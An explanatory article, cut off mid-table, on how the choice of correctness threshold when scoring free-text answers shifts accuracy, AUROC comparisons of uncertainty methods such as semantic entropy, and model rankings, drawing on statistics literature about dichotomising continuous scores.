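# How the choice of correctness threshold changes conclusions in model evaluations

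## From graded answers to right and wrong

Researchers often test a language model by giving it a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, and reporting how often it is right. Marking multiple-choice answers needs no judgement, but many benchmarks ask for free text. A free-text answer can be partly right, right but buried in other material, or right in words that the answer key lacks. Evaluators therefore often grade each answer on a scale first and then choose a cut-off. Answers that reach the cut-off count as correct and all others as incorrect. Changing the cut-off can change which model or method comes out ahead, even when the answers stay the same.

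Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, break a common form of this procedure into five stages. The model generates an answer. A correctness function, which is any procedure for comparing the answer with what the question called for, gives it a correctness score, usually from 0 to 1. The evaluator then dichotomises the score, meaning that a correctness threshold τ (the Greek letter tau) splits the answers into two categories:

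$$\text{label} = 1 \text{ if score} \geq \tau, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

The evaluator then applies an uncertainty method, which gives each answer a number for how unsure the model is. The method can use, for example, the probability the model assigned to its own words or how much several attempts at the same question disagree. Finally, the evaluator checks whether the answers with high uncertainty are the ones labelled incorrect. A study that only compares models skips the uncertainty method and reports the share of answers with label 1. According to Huang and colleagues, researchers usually pick τ by rule of thumb.

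### Ways of scoring an answer

Exact match is the strictest correctness function: 1 if the answer is identical to a reference answer, 0 if not. *SQuAD* (2016), a reading-comprehension benchmark, ignores punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the" before comparing. Token F1, from the same benchmark, gives credit for shared words. Precision P is the share of the answer's words that also occur in the reference, recall R is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the answer, and F1 combines them:

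$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Both measures are still in use. *BOS Summary* (2026) applies them with the same clean-up plus lower-casing, and takes the best score when a question has several reference answers. The two measures can give very different scores. "Monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough" scores 0 by exact match and 0.67 by token F1. Human answers to the *SQuAD* test questions scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1, a gap due mostly to inessential extra words like these.

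Extra words also lower an answer's token F1 score. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question whose reference answer is "Sweden". The answer "Sweden" scores 1.00 and "The country is Sweden" scores 0.40. The *SQuAD* clean-up, which removes articles, would raise the second score to 0.50. With τ at 0.5, the sentence is therefore wrong if "the" is counted and right if it is removed.

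Unlike token F1, ROUGE-L takes word order into account. Lin's *ROUGE* introduced it in 2004 for judging summaries. The metric finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and computes precision and recall from its length. Against the reference "police killed the gunman", the sentence "police kill the gunman" shares three of four words in order and scores 0.75. "The gunman kill police" shares two and still scores 0.5, even though it swaps killer and victim. Lin's summarisation tests used recall alone, whereas work on uncertainty mostly uses F1, so two studies can report different quantities under the name "ROUGE-L".

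Embedding similarity is meant to compare the meaning of texts regardless of their wording. A neural network turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions. SentenceBERT similarity compares the whole answer with the whole reference, while BERTScore pairs each word of the answer with the closest word in the reference. Both give graded scores, and a cut-off that suits one scoring function may not suit another. Santilli and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.8 for BERTScore and 0.1 for a simpler word-overlap score.

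An LLM judge is a second language model that reads the question, the reference answer and the answer being graded, then gives a mark. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, use one for SimpleQA, OpenAI's benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. Their judge labels each answer "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted", and when they read 300 graded answers themselves, they disagreed with it twice. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) compared how well LLM judges and token F1 agree with human markers. The weakest judge's correlation with the human markers was 0.653. Token F1 scores first had to be converted into labels using a threshold, and even at 0.3, the most lenient threshold tried, the correlation was only 0.451.

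A judge that returns labels can still have a threshold, written into its instructions. The SimpleQA prompt includes an example question about how many citations a paper has, with the reference answer "120k". An answer of 115k is correct and 113k is incorrect, because numbers must match to the last significant figure of the reference. The later prompt in *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) keeps the three grades but tests whether the number falls within a range stated in the reference, so whoever writes the range sets the threshold.

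Partial credit suits answers made of several parts. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) uses questions whose answers are lists of three to ten facts, such as the films an actor made in certain years. Exact match would mark a list with one wrong entry as entirely wrong, and ROUGE would give it a middling score without showing which entry was wrong. The paper's procedure pairs each entry in the answer with its closest counterpart in the reference, has a judge mark each pair separately, and computes precision, recall and F1 over entries instead of words. The paper found that judging the whole list at once agreed poorly with human marking. For agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps), the equivalent is the share of subtasks completed.

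The table below shows how far these functions diverge on four answers to a question asking for the names of Barack Obama's children. The judge's grades come from worked examples in the SimpleQA prompt, and the other columns follow from the definitions above. "F1 over names" applies the *ListQA* arithmetic to the two names.

| Answer | Reference | Exact match | Token F1 | ROUGE-L (F1) | F1 over names | Judge |
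|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sasha and malia obama | Malia Obama and Sasha Obama | 0 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 1.00 | correct |
| 40 words with both names and birth dates | Malia Obama and Sasha Obama | 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 1.00 | correct |
| Malia. | Malia and Sasha | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | incorrect |
| Malia, Sasha, and Susan. | Malia and Sasha | 0 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.80 | incorrect |

Exact match marks all four answers wrong. Token F1 scores the answer with the invented third daughter just below the first correct answer and far above the second. ROUGE-L scores both correct answers below both incorrect ones. (The references differ between the pairs, but using the shorter one throughout would lower the correct answers' scores further, to 0.29 and 0.14.) With either metric, any τ low enough to accept both correct answers also accepts an incorrect one, and with ROUGE-L it accepts both. F1 over names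 ranks the answers correctly, so the result depends on the threshold. At 0.9 it reproduces the judge's grades, at 0.75 it also accepts the answer that includes Susan, and at 0.6 it accepts all four.

### AUROC

Once every answer has a label, comparing two models only requires counting their correct answers. Comparing uncertainty methods is harder because their outputs run on different scales. Of the methods Huang and colleagues tested, some give values between 0 and 1 and another gives values above 100. The usual solution is to use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which depends only on the order in which a method ranks the answers.

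Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained the area under the curve (AUROC) to radiologists as an average over pairs of patients. One reader had rated 109 brain scans, 58 from healthy patients and 51 from diseased ones, on a scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". This gives 58 × 51 = 2,958 pairs of one healthy and one diseased patient. A pair scores 1 if the diseased patient's scan got the more suspicious rating, ½ for a tie and 0 if the healthy patient's scan did. The AUROC is the average score over all pairs, 0.893.

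For language models, each pair consists of one correct and one incorrect answer, and AUROC is the probability that the correct answer in a randomly chosen pair has the lower uncertainty, with ties counting half. A method that ranks at random gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers AUROC because it depends only on the order of the scores, and a model's stated confidence can be far too high overall but still rank correct answers above incorrect ones.

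### The threshold that AUROC removes and the one it keeps

A system that uses an uncertainty method needs a decision threshold, the level of uncertainty above which it flags or withholds an answer. In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) chose decision thresholds on one set of questions to catch a target share of wrong answers, then measured how far the share caught on new questions fell from that target. One method asks the model whether its own answer is true. When Llama-3-8B answered trivia questions, this method's average gap from the target was 0.035 with a threshold chosen on similar trivia questions and 0.255 with one chosen on school mathematics problems.

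AUROC doesn't require choosing a decision threshold. It is the area under a curve that plots, for every possible decision threshold, the share of incorrect answers flagged against the share of correct answers flagged by mistake. Bakman and colleagues, like many others, therefore call it "threshold-independent". But computing AUROC still requires labelling each answer as correct or incorrect, and when correctness is graded, those labels depend on the correctness threshold τ.

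The same thing happens outside language models. *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (2026) evaluates uncertainty scores for software that outlines brain tumours on scans. A case counts as an error if the software's outline overlaps too little with the reference outline. The study describes its AUROC as threshold-independent and also repeats the analysis with the required overlap at 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80. AUROC removes the need to choose an uncertainty threshold, but the overlap threshold must still be chosen. Because both are called thresholds, readers can easily assume that AUROC removes the need to choose either.

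### Five answers and two methods

Suppose a model has answered five questions and a correctness function has given answers A to E the scores 1.0, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. Two uncertainty methods rank them, from least to most uncertain, as follows:

- Method 1: C, B, A, D, E
- Method 2: A, B, E, D, C

With τ = 0.3, answers A, B and C are correct and D and E are incorrect, which gives 3 × 2 = 6 pairs. Method 1 ranks all three correct answers above both incorrect ones, so its AUROC is 6/6 = 1.00. Method 2 ranks A and B above both incorrect answers but ranks C as the most doubtful, below D and E. It therefore orders four of the six pairs correctly, and its AUROC is 4/6 = 0.67.

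Now raise τ to 0.5. Answer C, with its score of 0.4, becomes incorrect and nothing else changes. There are again six pairs, this time A and B against C, D and E. Method 1 loses A against C and B against C, because it ranks C as the safest answer, and drops to 0.67. Method 2 has A and B at the front and rises to 1.00. The remaining places where τ could fall complete the picture:

| τ | Correct answers | AUROC, method 1 | AUROC, method 2 |
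|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | A, B, C, D | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | A, B, C | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | A, B | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | A | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Method 1 is good at separating the bad answers from the rest. It ranks D and E last, in the right order, but reverses the top three. Method 2 is good at separating the good answers, ranking A and B first but reversing the bottom three. A low threshold tests how well a method picks out worthless answers, so it favours method 1, while a high threshold tests how well it picks out excellent ones and favours method 2. Both AUROCs are calculated correctly. Whether C should count as correct depends on how useful a 0.4 answer is to the person relying on it, which the uncertainty scores don't measure.

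The ranking of real methods can also change with the threshold. Huang and colleagues scored GPT-3.5-turbo's answers to trivia questions with ROUGE-L and varied the threshold τ. The method based on the improbability of the model's own words looked worst with τ below 0.2 and best with τ above 0.8.

### Level, gaps and order

Changing the threshold can change models' accuracy (the share of answers labelled correct), the gaps between models, or their order. Raising τ from 0.3 to 0.5 lowers each model's accuracy by the share of its answers that score at least 0.3 but less than 0.5. Suppose model X starts at 70% and model Y at 60%. If each has 20% of its answers in that band, they fall to 50% and 40%, and the gap stays at 10 points. If Y has 25% there instead, X still falls to 50% but Y falls to 35%. The gap grows to 15 points, which changes how much better X appears but leaves it ahead. The order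 changes only if X loses over 10 points more than Y does. For example, if X has 35% of its answers in the band and Y has 20%, X falls to 35% and Y to 40%.

A shift in scores doesn't distort a comparison if it affects every system equally, but it often doesn't. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on one set of questions about long chat histories and varied only the prompt that told the model how to answer. Average token F1 rose from 18.7% to 36.1% to 52.9% as the answers got terser. No threshold changed, but the two lower scores came from prompts used in two published papers, so anyone comparing scores across those papers could mistake a difference in wordiness for a difference in ability.

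The ranking of models can also depend on a seemingly minor rule for counting unanswered questions. SimpleQA grades these as "not attempted", and evaluators must decide how to count them before giving each model a single score. In the results of Wei and colleagues, GPT-4o answered 38.2% of all questions correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 28.9%. Counting only the questions each model attempted, Claude 3.5 Sonnet leads by 44.5% to 38.0%, because it declined to answer about a third of the questions and GPT-4o declined almost none.

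## What statistics says about cutting a score in two

Researchers in psychology, medicine and education were cutting graded scores in two long before anyone tested a language model. Psychologists sort people into "high" and "low" anxiety, doctors call a patient hypertensive above a certain blood pressure, and school authorities count the pupils who reach a pass mark. The statistical literature on psychology and medicine mostly covers the information lost when a score is cut in two. The literature on school tests covers how gaps between groups grow or shrink depending on where the pass mark is, which is closer to the problem of ranking models.

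### The information a cut throws away

*On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables* (MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues, 2002) describes four people, A to D, in order along a scale. B and C are close together on either side of the middle, while A and D are further out. A cut in the middle treats A and B as equal, C and D as equal, and B as being as different from C as A is from D. The same happens to four answers that score 0.05, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.95 when τ is 0.5. The first two count as equally wrong and the last two as equally correct.

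Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, worked out how much this weakens a correlation, the number r between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities follow each other along a straight line. Suppose both quantities follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and a researcher cuts one of them so that a share p of the cases falls on one side. The correlation becomes

$$r_{\text{cut}} = r \cdot \frac{\varphi(z)}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

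where z is the distance of the cut from the mean in standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at that point. To see where the factor comes from, give each case a 1 if it lies above the cut and a 0 if it lies below. Measure both original quantities in standard deviations. The covariance of these labels with the quantity that the researcher cut (covariance is correlation before rescaling to the range from −1 to 1) equals φ(z). Their covariance with the other quantity is therefore r times φ(z). Dividing by √(p(1−p)), the standard deviation of a column of 0s and 1s, turns this into a correlation.

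| Cases on the smaller side of the cut | Distance of cut from mean | Factor | Factor squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 31% | 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| 16% | 1.0 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| 10% | 1.28 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| 7% | 1.5 | 0.52 | 0.27 |

The squared factor gives roughly the share of the sample that effectively remains after the cut. In one of Cohen's examples, the true correlation is 0.30 and a researcher with 80 cases has a 78% chance of detecting it. Cutting one quantity at the mean lowers that chance to 57%, as much as discarding 30 of the 80 cases and keeping graded scores for the rest. For an 80% chance of detection, the researcher needs 84 cases with graded scores, 133 after a cut at the mean, and about 250 after a 10/90 cut.

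A loss of this size can change a study's conclusion. MacCallum and colleagues drew 50 cases at random from an artificial population with a true correlation of 0.40. In the graded data, the correlation was 0.30 and the p-value (the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no relationship) was 0.03, which counts as evidence of a relationship by the usual 5% standard. After a median split into two groups of 25, the correlation fell to 0.21 and the p-value rose to 0.15, which does not meet that standard.

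The same factor applies when an evaluator compares two models by their pass rates. Suppose the models' scores have bell-shaped distributions with equal spread, and their means differ by a small amount δ, measured in standard deviations. The pass rates then differ by about φ(z) times δ. The random error over n questions is √(p(1−p)/n) for each pass rate, against 1/√n for each average score. The difference therefore shrinks relative to the random error by Cohen's factor. On a 500-question benchmark, pass rates at a threshold that half the answers reach are about as informative as average scores on 320 questions. If only a tenth of the answers reach the threshold, the equivalent is about 170 questions. With less information, the evaluator is more likely to rank two closely matched models in the wrong order by chance.

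The factor also depends on how hard the test is. *Transparent Meta-Analysis of Prospective Memory and Aging* discusses tests of whether people remember to do something they planned. Most of these tests record only success or failure, although the underlying ability varies by degree. The same effect of age therefore looks smaller on a test that nearly everyone passes or nearly everyone fails than on one that half pass.

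AUROC, by contrast, can rise by several points when τ moves away from the median, even if the method and the answers stay the same. Suppose a correctness score and a confidence score both follow the bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5. The AUROC is about 0.73 if τ is at the median and about 0.77 if only the top tenth of answers reach τ. The top tenth differ from the rest by more, on average, than the top half differ from the bottom half, so they are easier to tell apart. But an extreme cut also makes the estimate less precise. Among 100 answers, an even split gives 2,500 pairs to average over, while a 10/90 split gives 900, all of which involve the same ten answers.

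Applying a decision threshold as well means cutting both quantities, the uncertainty and the correctness score. Cohen assumed that the factor simply applies twice, so that two cuts at the mean leave 0.64 of the original correlation. MacCallum and colleagues point out that this is wrong and give the exact result for normal data:

$$r_{\text{both cut}} = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin(r)$$

The two rules give similar results for weak correlations but not for strong ones. A correlation of 0.40 falls to 0.26 under the exact rule and 0.25 under Cohen's, while a correlation of 0.90 falls to 0.71 and 0.57, respectively. In the sample of 50, cutting both quantities in two left a correlation of 0.06.

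Cutting a score in two can also make an effect appear where there is none. In another example from MacCallum and colleagues, with 100 cases, two quantities correlated with an outcome at 0.70 and 0.35, and with each other at 0.50. The weaker quantity added nothing once the analysis accounted for the stronger one, because 0.50 × 0.70 is exactly 0.35. After median splits of both, the weaker quantity had a statistically significant effect of its own. Splitting the stronger quantity into "high" and "low" discards some of its information, and the weaker quantity carries part of that information because the two are correlated. An evaluator who tries to control for answer length by sorting answers into "short" and "long" runs the same risk.

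### Choosing the cut after seeing the results

Although a cut weakens a correlation on average, it can strengthen it in a particular sample. MacCallum and colleagues simulated 10,000 samples for each combination of several sample sizes and true correlations. When the true correlation was 0.30, a median split raised the correlation in 2,430 of the 10,000 samples with 50 cases each, and in 434 of the 10,000 with 300 cases each. A stronger relationship after a split may therefore be due to chance, and trying many cuts makes such a result more likely.

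Medical researchers have often tried every cutpoint within some range, kept the one with the smallest p-value and called it "optimal". According to Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei (2006), in *Dichotomizing continuous predictors in multiple regression*, this search finds a "significant" effect in 25–50% of cases where none exists, instead of the nominal 5%. It also exaggerates the size of the effect.

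Holländer, Sauerbrei and Schumacher's *Estimating the Effect of a Prognostic or Risk Factor* uses data from 109 breast cancer patients to show that searching for the best cutpoint can produce false positives. The researchers tested whether the share of tumour cells that were copying their DNA predicted how long patients stayed free of relapse. The best-looking cutpoint was 10.7%, and patients above it had 2.37 times the risk of those below, with a p-value of 0.007. The researchers then randomly shuffled the cell measurements among the patients to remove any real relationship, and searched for the best cutpoint again. In 100 repetitions, they got a "significant" result 44 times. None of the 100 estimated effects was close to zero, because the search always picked an extreme one. Correcting for the search reduced the significant results to five, the number expected by chance at the 5% level,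 and raised the original p-value from 0.007 to 0.123.

Cutpoints chosen this way are also unstable. Royston and colleagues looked for the best age at which to divide 207 patients with a liver disease into "young" and "old". It was 45 when they considered age alone and 65 when they took other risk factors into account. At 65, the older group appeared to have 4.2 times the risk of death. They then chose the cutpoint on one half of the patients and applied it to the other half, and the median estimate over 50 random divisions was 1.8 times the risk.

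An evaluator who tries nine values of τ and reports the one that puts a new method furthest ahead is running the same kind of search, and trying several correctness functions widens it. Nine thresholds on one set of answers give similar results, so the inflation should be smaller than from trying every possible cutpoint. But a reader who sees only the chosen threshold can't tell how many others the evaluator tried.

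### Defences of the practice

Psychologists seldom explain in print why they cut a score in two. MacCallum and colleagues reviewed 958 articles published in three psychology journals from 1998 to 2000. In 110 of them, researchers had dichotomised a graded measure, and only 22 of those articles gave a reason.

DeCoster, Iselin and Gallucci (2009), in *A Conceptual and Empirical Examination of Justifications for Dichotomization*, asked researchers for reasons to cut a graded measure into two categories. They contacted 66 researchers who had published work with dichotomised measures, and 53 who had published in a research methods journal and might know of cases where a cut does better. They then tested the reasons by logic and simulation. Graded measures did better in most conditions and never did substantially worse, although the two-category version did as well or better in some specific situations.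 Hemelstrand and Inoue (2025), in *Stop Splitting Hairs*, ran six simulations aimed at language research and found that cutting almost always increased the standard error, the usual measure of an estimate's imprecision.

MacCallum and colleagues argue that cutting a score doesn't reliably make a test more demanding, because cuts sometimes strengthen correlations by chance and sometimes create effects where none existed. They are responding to the common argument that an effect must be strong if it survives a cut. They add that a researcher who wanted a more demanding test could get one by using fewer participants or worse measurements, which nobody recommends.

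A better argument is that the two categories are real and the graded score is only a noisy sign of them. MacCallum and colleagues accept this in principle but want researchers to show that the categories exist, using statistical methods designed to find them. This is easy to show for factual questions with a single answer. The answer "Paris" is either right or wrong, and a ROUGE-L score of 0.4 doesn't mean that it is 40% true. But the argument only justifies a cut that separates the two categories, and in the example of Obama's children, no ROUGE-L threshold separated the correct answers from the incorrect ones. The argument therefore favors a judge that directly labels answers right or wrong over a cut through a word-overlap score.

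Some scores are more reliable at one end than at the other. Nunes, Trappenberg and Alda (2020), in *Asymmetrical reliability of the Alda score favours a dichotomous representation*, studied a scale from 0 to 10 for how well lithium works in people with bipolar disorder. Researchers usually count a score of 7 or more as a response. Fifty-nine raters at 18 sites scored twelve written cases. In three of the four cases with a reference score of 9, the average score at every site was at least 7. For one case with a reference score of 5, the site averages ranged from 1 to 7.5. When Nunes and colleagues added enough noise to their model of the ratings, the two-category version carried more information about the true category than the full scale did about the true score.

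Merging marks can't add information, by a basic theorem of information theory, so the advantage must come from how the study modelled noise. It pooled the ratings on each side of the cut before adding the noise, so the two-category version had more ratings for the same amount of noise. Even so, if the marks in the middle of a scale are mostly noise, an analysis that takes every mark at face value can do worse than one that uses only which side of the cut each mark falls on. This could be true of an LLM judge that gives consistent marks to excellent answers and scattered marks to mediocre ones.

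Streiner (2002), in *Breaking up is Hard to Do*, accepts dichotomising only when a measure is highly skewed or has a non-linear relationship with another. Cohen doesn't accept it even then, and neither do MacCallum and colleagues, because a researcher can keep the detail by transforming the skewed measure or fitting a curve. A single cut also hides any curve in the data.

The dispute resumed in 2015, when Iacobucci, Posavac and colleagues, in *Toward a more nuanced understanding of the statistical properties*, defended the median split in one common design, where researchers assign people to conditions at random and also split them on one measured trait. The trait is then unrelated to the condition, so the split shouldn't create false effects, and a larger sample can make up for the lost information. *Median splits, Type II errors, and false–positive consumer psychology* (2015) disputed this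 reasoning and reported technical errors in the simulations. *A researcher's guide to regression, discretization, and median splits of continuous variables* (2015) replied that researchers can avoid the drawbacks of splitting altogether by leaving the trait graded. This reply is even stronger for model evaluations, because new questions cost money to write and run, while the graded scores already exist.

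The remaining argument for cutting a score in two is that some decisions have only two options. Royston and colleagues call two categories "necessary and sensible" in the clinic, because a doctor has to treat a patient or not, but they see no need for them in research. Someone deciding whether to send a model's answer to a customer faces the same kind of choice as the doctor. That choice justifies a threshold set at the point where an answer becomes good enough to send, but not one picked because it is a round number.

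### Pass-rate gaps in school testing

The points above concern how well a study can detect a difference. Research on school tests has shown that moving a cut can also change the direction of a trend, even with so many pupils that chance has almost no effect on the results.

American states report the percentage of pupils who reach a level such as "proficient", and officials compare these percentages between groups and over time. Holland (2002), in *Two Measures of Change in the Gaps Between the CDFs of Test-Score Distributions*, describes two ways to measure the gap between two groups. Both use the cumulative distribution function (CDF), a curve that shows for every score what share of the group fell below it. Education Week's *Student Achievement* (2002) explains that such charts show the whole range of performance at once. With one curve for each group, the vertical distance between the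 curves at the pass mark is the difference in pass rates. The horizontal distance is the difference in scores between pupils at the same percentile of their groups, such as the two medians.

Suppose one group of pupils has a mean score of 0.5 and another has a mean of −0.5, and each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A year later, every pupil scores 0.5 higher.

| Pass mark | Gap before | Gap after |
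|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% − 31% = 38 points | 84% − 50% = 34 points |
| 0.25 | 60% − 23% = 37 points | 77% − 40% = 37 points |
| 1 | 31% − 7% = 24 points | 50% − 16% = 34 points |

The horizontal gap between the groups is 1 in both years. But with a pass mark of 0, the lower group seems to be catching up, while with a pass mark of 1 it seems to be falling further behind. At 0.25, it seems to do neither.

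This happens because a pass rate changes only when pupils cross the mark. Everyone gained 0.5, so with the mark at 0, the new passes are the pupils who used to score between −0.5 and 0. This range contains 19% of the lower group and 15% of the higher group. The lower group's share is larger because the range starts at that group's mean, where its scores are most concentrated. With the mark at 1, the new passes are the pupils who used to score between 0.5 and 1, a range that contains 19% of the higher group but only 9% of the lower group.

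One of the two measures can show a gap narrowing while the other shows it widening. Holland shows that this happens easily when the curves shift slightly to the left or right, as they often do in real data. If the lower group in the example gains 0.6 instead of 0.5, its mean is only 0.9 below the other group's, so the horizontal gap has narrowed. But with a pass mark of 1, the gap in pass rates has widened from 24 points to 32. Holland recommends showing the fuller distributions alongside any single measure of a changing gap.

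*The Problem with "Proficiency"* (Ho, 2008) discusses this problem under No Child Left Behind, the American law that held schools to account for the percentage of pupils who were proficient. *Estimating Achievement Gaps* cites both Holland and Ho on how the gap depends on the pass mark, and describes a partial remedy: converting each pass rate back into a position on the bell curve. In the example, pass rates of 69% and 31% become 0.5 and −0.5, and pass rates of 31% and 7% become −0.5 and −1.5, so the gap is 1 at both pass marks. This works only if both groups' scores are normally distributed with equal spread. Word-overlap scores on short answers don't meet that condition, because many of them are exactly 0 or 1.

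The same problem can affect claims that one kind of model is catching up with another. If the scores of a small and a large model improve by the same amount, the gap in their accuracy can shrink under a lenient τ and grow under a strict one.

### Orders that no threshold can reverse

In the first school example the size of the gap depended on the pass mark, but the order didn't. The group with the higher mean had the higher pass rate at every mark. To see when this holds for models, write $G_A(\tau)$ for the share of model A's answers that score at least τ, which is A's pass rate at that threshold. No threshold puts model B ahead if

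$$G_A(\tau) \geq G_B(\tau) \text{ for every } \tau.$$

Statisticians call this condition first-order stochastic dominance. It is exact: if the inequality fails at any threshold, B is ahead at that threshold. On a chart of the two pass-rate curves, A's curve lies on or above B's everywhere. (On Holland's charts, which show the share below each score, A's curve would lie on or below B's.)

A can dominate B even if B does better on some questions. Suppose A scores 0.9 and 0.3 on two questions and B scores 0.2 and 0.8. B does much better on the second question, but A's higher score is above B's (0.9 against 0.8), and so is its lower score (0.3 against 0.2). A's pass rate is therefore at least as high as B's at every threshold.

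A higher average isn't enough, however. For scores between 0 and 1, the average score is the area under the pass-rate curve:

$$\text{average score} = \int_0^1 G(\tau)\, d\tau$$

On a scale from 0 to 1, an answer that scores 0.6 passes at every threshold from 0 to 0.6, which is 60% of the range, so the average score equals the average pass rate over all thresholds. If model A dominates model B, meaning A's pass rate is at least as high at every threshold, A's average score must be at least as high too. But A can also have the higher average by leading at most thresholds and trailing at the rest.

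This happens when one model is more consistent than the other. Suppose a consistent model's scores have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1, an uneven model's scores have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and both distributions are bell-shaped.

| τ | Consistent model | Uneven model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 84% | 50% |
| 0.65 | 31% | 31% |
| 0.8 | 2% | 16% |

Below 0.65 the consistent model is ahead, by a wide margin at 0.5. Above 0.65 the uneven model is ahead, because it produces more excellent answers as well as more bad ones. (A bell curve this wide runs past 0 and 1 at the ends. Real scores would pile up at the limits, which doesn't affect pass rates at thresholds in between.)

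Two normal distributions with different spreads always cross exactly once. The crossing is where the threshold is the same number of standard deviations from both means:

$$\tau^* = \frac{\mu_A \sigma_B - \mu_B \sigma_A}{\sigma_B - \sigma_A}$$

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. For the two models this gives (0.18 − 0.05)/0.2 = 0.65. If the spreads are equal, the curves never cross and the model with the higher mean dominates. A larger difference in means can push the crossing out of range. If the consistent model's mean were 0.9, the crossing would be at 1.1, and no threshold between 0 and 1 would reverse the order. Rankings are therefore most fragile when the averages are close and the spreads differ.

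With real data, the curves are based on a limited number of questions, so they can cross by chance, especially near the ends, where there are few answers and the curves almost touch. A crossing that depends on three or four answers is weak evidence of which model is better at that threshold.

Dominance depends only on the order of the scores. Squaring every score, for example, could change which model has the higher average, but it can't affect dominance, because the same answers that used to reach 0.5 now reach 0.25 and no others do. Switching to a different correctness function, however, can change the order of the answers, so a model that dominates under one function may not dominate under another.

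### Why dominance doesn't settle AUROC comparisons

Dominance compares two sets of scores, but two uncertainty methods tested on one model's answers share a single set. The methods differ only in how they rank the answers, which the distribution of scores doesn't show. That is why the two methods in the five-answer example could change places while the scores stayed the same.

The same difficulty arises when comparing one method across two models. Model A's scores may dominate model B's, giving A the higher pass rate, while A's uncertainty values are no better than random numbers and B's rank its answers perfectly by score. The AUROC is then about 0.5 for A and exactly 1 for B at every threshold that leaves both correct and incorrect answers.

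The threshold τ affects AUROC because it determines which pairs of answers count. Two answers form a pair only if τ falls between their scores. Answers with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 therefore form a pair at most thresholds, while answers with scores of 0.55 and 0.45 do so only if τ is between 0.45 and 0.55. As τ rises, some pairs drop out and others come in.

Method 1's AUROC is at least as high as method 2's at every threshold if method 1 orders every pair of answers with different scores at least as well as method 2 does. Its average is then at least as high over whichever pairs a threshold selects. This condition is much stricter than dominance. It is sufficient but not necessary, since an advantage on some pairs can make up for a disadvantage on others at the same threshold. Real methods will rarely meet it, because two methods that use different evidence will each get some pairs right that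 the other gets wrong.

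## The 0.3 cut-off in tests of uncertainty methods

Researchers who test uncertainty methods often count an answer as correct if its word overlap with the reference answer passes a fixed value. An influential paper from 2023 set the value at 0.3, and other papers have used values from 0.1 to 1.0. Huang and colleagues found that the choice can change which method looks best.

### Semantic entropy

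*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy, which later papers often use as the baseline to beat. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies and ignores differences in wording. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may give the same answer as "Paris" on one attempt and "It's Paris" on the next.

The model first answers the same question several times, usually ten. A smaller model then sorts the answers into groups with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. "Paris" and "It's Paris" pass this test. "On 1 October 1998" and "in 1998" fail it, because the date implies the year but the year doesn't imply the date. The method then adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group and computes the entropy of the totals:

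$$\text{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\ln p(c \mid x)$$

Here x is the question and p(c | x) is the total probability of the answers in group c. Semantic entropy is 0 if every answer means the same thing, and it rises as the probability spreads over more meanings. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. Treating these as three different answers gives an entropy of 0.94. Grouping the first two gives totals of 0.9 and 0.1, and a semantic entropy of 0.33.

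Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, added a version for models whose probabilities are hidden from users. It counts how many answers fall into each group, so a 7–3 split among ten answers gives an entropy of 0.61. They designed the method to detect "confabulations", wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. It misses false facts that a model has learnt and repeats every time, because consistent answers have low semantic entropy. The method still had an average AUROC of 0.790 over 30 combinations of models and question sets, against 0.691 for entropy computed on the wording.

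### Which thresholds the papers used

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA and CoQA. The model had to answer TriviaQA's quiz questions from memory, but for CoQA it could read the passage each question was about. They counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score was above 0.3. To check this rule, they marked 200 answers from each benchmark by hand. The rule's labels matched theirs on 96% of the TriviaQA answers and 89% of the CoQA answers.

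They also rescored the answers with stricter rules and compared semantic entropy with one other method, length-normalised entropy, which measures variation in wording and adjusts for answer length.

| Rule for "correct" | TriviaQA accuracy | Semantic entropy (AUROC) | Normalised entropy (AUROC) | CoQA accuracy | Semantic entropy (AUROC) | Normalised entropy (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
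| ROUGE-L above 0.3 | 50.6% | 0.828 | 0.802 | 82.4% | 0.767 | 0.753 |
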